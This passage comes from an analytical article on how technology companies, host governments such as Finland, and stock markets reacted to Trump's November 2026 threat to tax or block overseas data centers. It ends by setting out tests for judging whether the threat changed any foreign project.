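Microsoft gave the clearest response, which Prokerala covered under the headline *Microsoft defends overseas data centres after Trump threatens penalties*. A general defense commits Microsoft to little, because the company could keep defending foreign data centers while dropping one of them or renting where it had planned to build. Saying nothing could have been riskier, because its foreign customers will want to know whether they can still expect new capacity nearby.

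Neither the Associated Press report on the threat nor the timeline in Semblen's *Trump Threatens Tax on Overseas Data Centers*, a news aggregator's overview of 40 articles and posts up to November 22, includes a company's response to Trump. The AP report does include comments from Google and Meta officials, but they were talking about winning the trust of American communities, not about building abroad.

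This does not mean that the companies refused to comment. The Associated Press had a story out before 1 p.m. Washington time on November 20, which was too early for most companies to have agreed on an answer. Some may also have replied privately to the White House. Apart from Microsoft, the companies' positions have to be pieced together from what they said or did before the threat:

- Google said in October that it would resume work in Finland once the environmental assessments were complete, so it would gain little from arguing with Trump before then.
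- Amazon's German investment is all for 2027, so the company has not yet had to show whether it will go ahead.
- Meta has no large AI project of its own abroad to defend.
- Oracle and OpenAI depend on US export licenses for the chips in Abu Dhabi, which gives both a reason to avoid a public dispute with the administration.

Semblen's timeline includes no statement from an industry group, although a trade association could criticize the threat without exposing any one company to Trump's anger. CCIA's estimate of the cost of chip tariffs dates from October, before Trump made the threat. Semblen reports that the Latin American news agency MercoPress predicted the affected companies and Congress would probably oppose a penalty.

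Investors have had few scheduled chances to ask about the threat. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had all reported September-quarter results before November 20 and normally report again in late January or early February. Oracle's quarter ended on November 30, so it will probably be the first of the five hyperscalers to take analysts' questions, in December.

### What the host governments have said

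Finland had the most reason to respond, because Trump said he would not allow a data center there. Suopanki and Kaleva reported calm comments by Orpo and Stubb, but those comments are from September, when Trump had only complained about Google's plan. They do not show how either leader would respond to a tax or a ban.

The Finnish newspaper Ilta-Sanomat published a professor's assessment of Google's Finnish project on November 21. *Professori arvioi* (2026), a short version republished by Cedar News, says that the professor considered why Trump had brought up Finland and what might follow, and that the project's leaders have plenty to think about. It does not name the professor or give a conclusion, so it is not evidence that Google will stay or leave.

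Semblen's timeline lists no reaction from the Finnish government, the European Commission, the British government or any other host. These governments may have had nothing definite to respond to. A lack of international coverage is unlikely to be the reason, since 16 of the 35 sources that Semblen tracked were international outlets. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas* that the White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

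A formal complaint would also be harder to make than in an ordinary tariff dispute. The European Commission handles trade policy for the EU and can retaliate when the United States taxes European goods. Here, the United States would be taxing its own companies. Finland would lose construction jobs and investment, but no Finnish exporter would pay a higher tariff.

Britain has another reason to avoid a public argument about data centers. The United States has already suspended work on the two countries' technology agreement once, over unrelated trade disputes, and a public argument could make the agreement harder to revive. The tax Britain would be opposing might also never be imposed.

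Qatar went ahead with its chip deal on November 23. The US and Qatar had almost certainly negotiated most of it before Trump spoke, so the announcement is weak evidence of how Qatar would react to a tax. But Trump's administration still approved more foreign capacity after his threat.

### Did the threat move share prices?

The threat may have contributed to the fall in technology shares on November 20, but the evidence points mainly to other causes. The table shows some of the day's falls. The figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Equinix and Digital Realty come from Ehsan, and the rest come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Ehsan's figures are approximate, because the index figures on the same page differ from the official closing values.

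| Share or index | Fall on November 20 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2.70% | Google's parent, with new sites planned in Finland |
| Microsoft | 2.77% | Owns and leases data centers in many countries |
| S&P 500 | 3.70% | 500 large American companies |
| Amazon | 4.10% | Owns AWS, with large foreign regions |
| Equinix | 4.89% | Rents out data center space worldwide |
| Nasdaq Composite | 5.28% | All shares on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology |
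| Digital Realty | 6.63% | Rents out data center space worldwide |
| S&P 500 technology sector | 7.11% | The technology companies in the S&P 500 |
| CoreWeave | 12.02% | American neocloud, with most of its sites in the United States |
| Nvidia | 14.01% | Designs AI chips for sites everywhere |

Fear of a foreign data center tax does not seem to have driven the market's fall. Trump's only example was Alphabet's Finnish project, yet Alphabet fell less than the S&P 500. Nvidia fell five times as much, although it can sell chips to a data center in Texas as easily as to one in Finland. Xinhua links Nvidia's fall to reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting.

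AI shares had also been falling for weeks. Nvidia closed on Friday more than 40% below its October 6 peak, and most of that loss came before that day. The market had also fallen on Thursday on worries that the AI boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

The timing of Friday's events is consistent with the threat having a small effect on share prices, but does not establish one. Technology shares were already falling just before noon in New York, according to Associated Press' *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026). News of the threat came out within the next hour. Associated Press' *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026) reports that by about 2 p.m., losses had grown and the S&P 500 was 10% below its October record. Both that article and the agency's closing report, *S&P 500 sinks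 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), attribute the decline to AI shares.

The share prices of Equinix and Digital Realty are the best evidence that Trump's threat had an effect. Both companies build and lease out data centers around the world, so a tax or ban would hit their core business, as Ehsan notes. Both stocks fell more than the S&P 500, Digital Realty by almost 3 percentage points more. They are also property companies, which often hold up better when bond yields fall. Treasury yields fell sharply that day, so something specific to data centers probably hurt them. But that could just as well have been fear of weaker demand for AI computing, which would hurt data centers in the United States as well as abroad. Ehsan concludes that it is unclear how much Trump's remarks contributed.

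Even if investors fully believed the threat, it would barely affect the largest companies' share prices. A hypothetical 10% tax on all of Google's planned €13 billion investment in Finland would cost about $1.5 billion. Alphabet was worth $3.35 trillion, so the tax would reduce its value by about 0.05%, or 12 cents a share. By comparison, the shares fell by more than $7 that day. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in one quarter, nearly seven times what Google plans to spend in Finland in a year.

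The small falls in Alphabet's and Microsoft's share prices therefore do not show that investors dismissed the threat. A tax on every existing foreign data center would have different implications, but Trump's wording suggests he was referring to new construction.

### How to tell whether the threat changed a project

A change to a foreign project counts as a result of the threat only if it passes three tests:

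- It came after November 20.
- The company, or a credible news report, connects it to the threat.
- No other cause explains it as well.

The table applies these tests to five changes or decisions that someone could blame on Trump.

| Event | Date | After the threat? | Connected to it? | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Stargate UK | April 2026 | No | No | Energy costs, regulation and OpenAI's spending cuts |
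| Google stops work at Muhos and Kajaani | October 2026 | No | No | Unfinished environmental assessments |
| Microsoft cancels a British project with Nscale | October 2026 | No | No | Not needed, because it came first |
| Finnish authority limits work at Muhos to essential water management | November 24, 2026 | Yes | No | Water pollution and missing permits |
| Nvidia halts server shipments to four Asian countries | Reported November 26, 2026 | Yes | No | The November 16 chip rules |

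The October pause at Google's Muhos site cannot have been a response to Trump's threat, because Euronews' *Finland orders pause on Google AI data centres over environmental concerns* (2026) reported it more than six weeks earlier.

The Finnish authority's decision of November 24 to restrict Google's site continued a dispute about water that had started in August. It came four days after Trump said he would not allow the Finnish project, but nothing connects it to Washington. The decision would very probably have been the same if Trump had never mentioned Finland.

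Muhos could still become a test case in 2027. If the environmental assessments end in the spring and Google does not return, they will no longer explain the delay. If Google then said that the threatened tax had changed its calculations, and no other obstacle remained, the case would meet all three conditions. If Google gave no reason, rising costs and local opposition would still be possible explanations.

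These tests will miss some real effects, because companies rarely explain why they drop a project. A company that feared a tax might cite weak demand, or quietly let an option on land expire. Other explanations for cancelling, for example, a Spanish data center this winter are also unusually easy to find. Falling AI shares make it harder to raise money, and the 10-year Treasury yield was about 5% in the week of the threat. Xinhua reports that investors considered another increase in US interest rates in December nearly certain.

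Comparing foreign and American projects would help separate the threat's effect from that of financing costs. Higher interest rates raise costs for sites in both Ohio and Spain. If several companies cut their foreign plans but kept or expanded their American ones, financing costs alone would not explain the pattern, and the threat would become a more likely cause even if no company mentioned it. The comparison is imperfect because local problems, such as electricity prices in Britain, can also make companies favor American sites.

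A company could also overstate the threat's effect by blaming Trump for a cancellation it had already decided on, or by presenting an American project it was planning anyway as one it had moved from abroad. According to Deutscher, Trump told reporters that if companies would not build in Texas or California, they would go to West Virginia. If Google announced a site there, Trump might call it a replacement for Finland, but that would be convincing only if Google also reduced its Finnish plans by a similar amount.

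Opening a foreign data center soon after the threat would also not show that a company was defying Trump, because it would have chosen the site and ordered the equipment long before. Microsoft added 24 data centers across five continents in the three months to September, Ehsan reports. At that rate, it would add about four more in the 15 days after the threat, probably including some abroad. A new foreign contract signed after November 20 would be better evidence of defiance. The Qatari agreement is the closest example so far, but it authorizes chips and does not commit a particular American company to build.

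### Do the companies doubt the threat, or is it too early to tell?

The companies may have made no visible changes because they do not expect the threat to become policy. That doubt would be reasonable, since Stan found no written policy behind the threat, and a tax would need votes from a Congress that Democrats will control from January. The Qatari deal also followed the threat within days.

But ignoring Trump altogether would be risky for the companies. His emergency tariffs lasted about a year before the Supreme Court ended them, and he could refuse chip licenses without a vote in Congress. Even a company that thinks a tax is unlikely might delay a large foreign commitment until it knows more, especially if waiting a few months would do little harm.

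The other explanation is that two weeks is too short for a change to appear. Suppose that each of the six companies will change one foreign project because of the threat, and is equally likely to announce the change on any day in the following six months. Each company then has about an 8% chance of announcing its change within 15 days. If the companies decide independently, there is about a 60% chance that none of them announces a change in that time. Two weeks without an announcement are therefore only weak evidence that the companies doubt the threat.

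Six months may even be too fast. Large data centers involve land purchases, power contracts and leases that last for decades, and leaving them can be expensive. No tax exists yet, and companies have little reason to redesign a project before they know who would have to pay one. Deutscher expects that a significant tax may lead some companies to revise their investment plans.

Lack of time is the stronger explanation for the two quiet weeks, because it would have kept the companies quiet whether or not they took Trump seriously. Their next large commitments will be more informative. One could be Google's final investment decision on Muhos, which was still open in 2025. If Google approves the investment while the threat stands, it will be betting billions of euros that the tax never comes or is low enough to pay. If Google finishes the assessments but keeps postponing the decision, it may be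 taking Trump more seriously than its public statements suggest.
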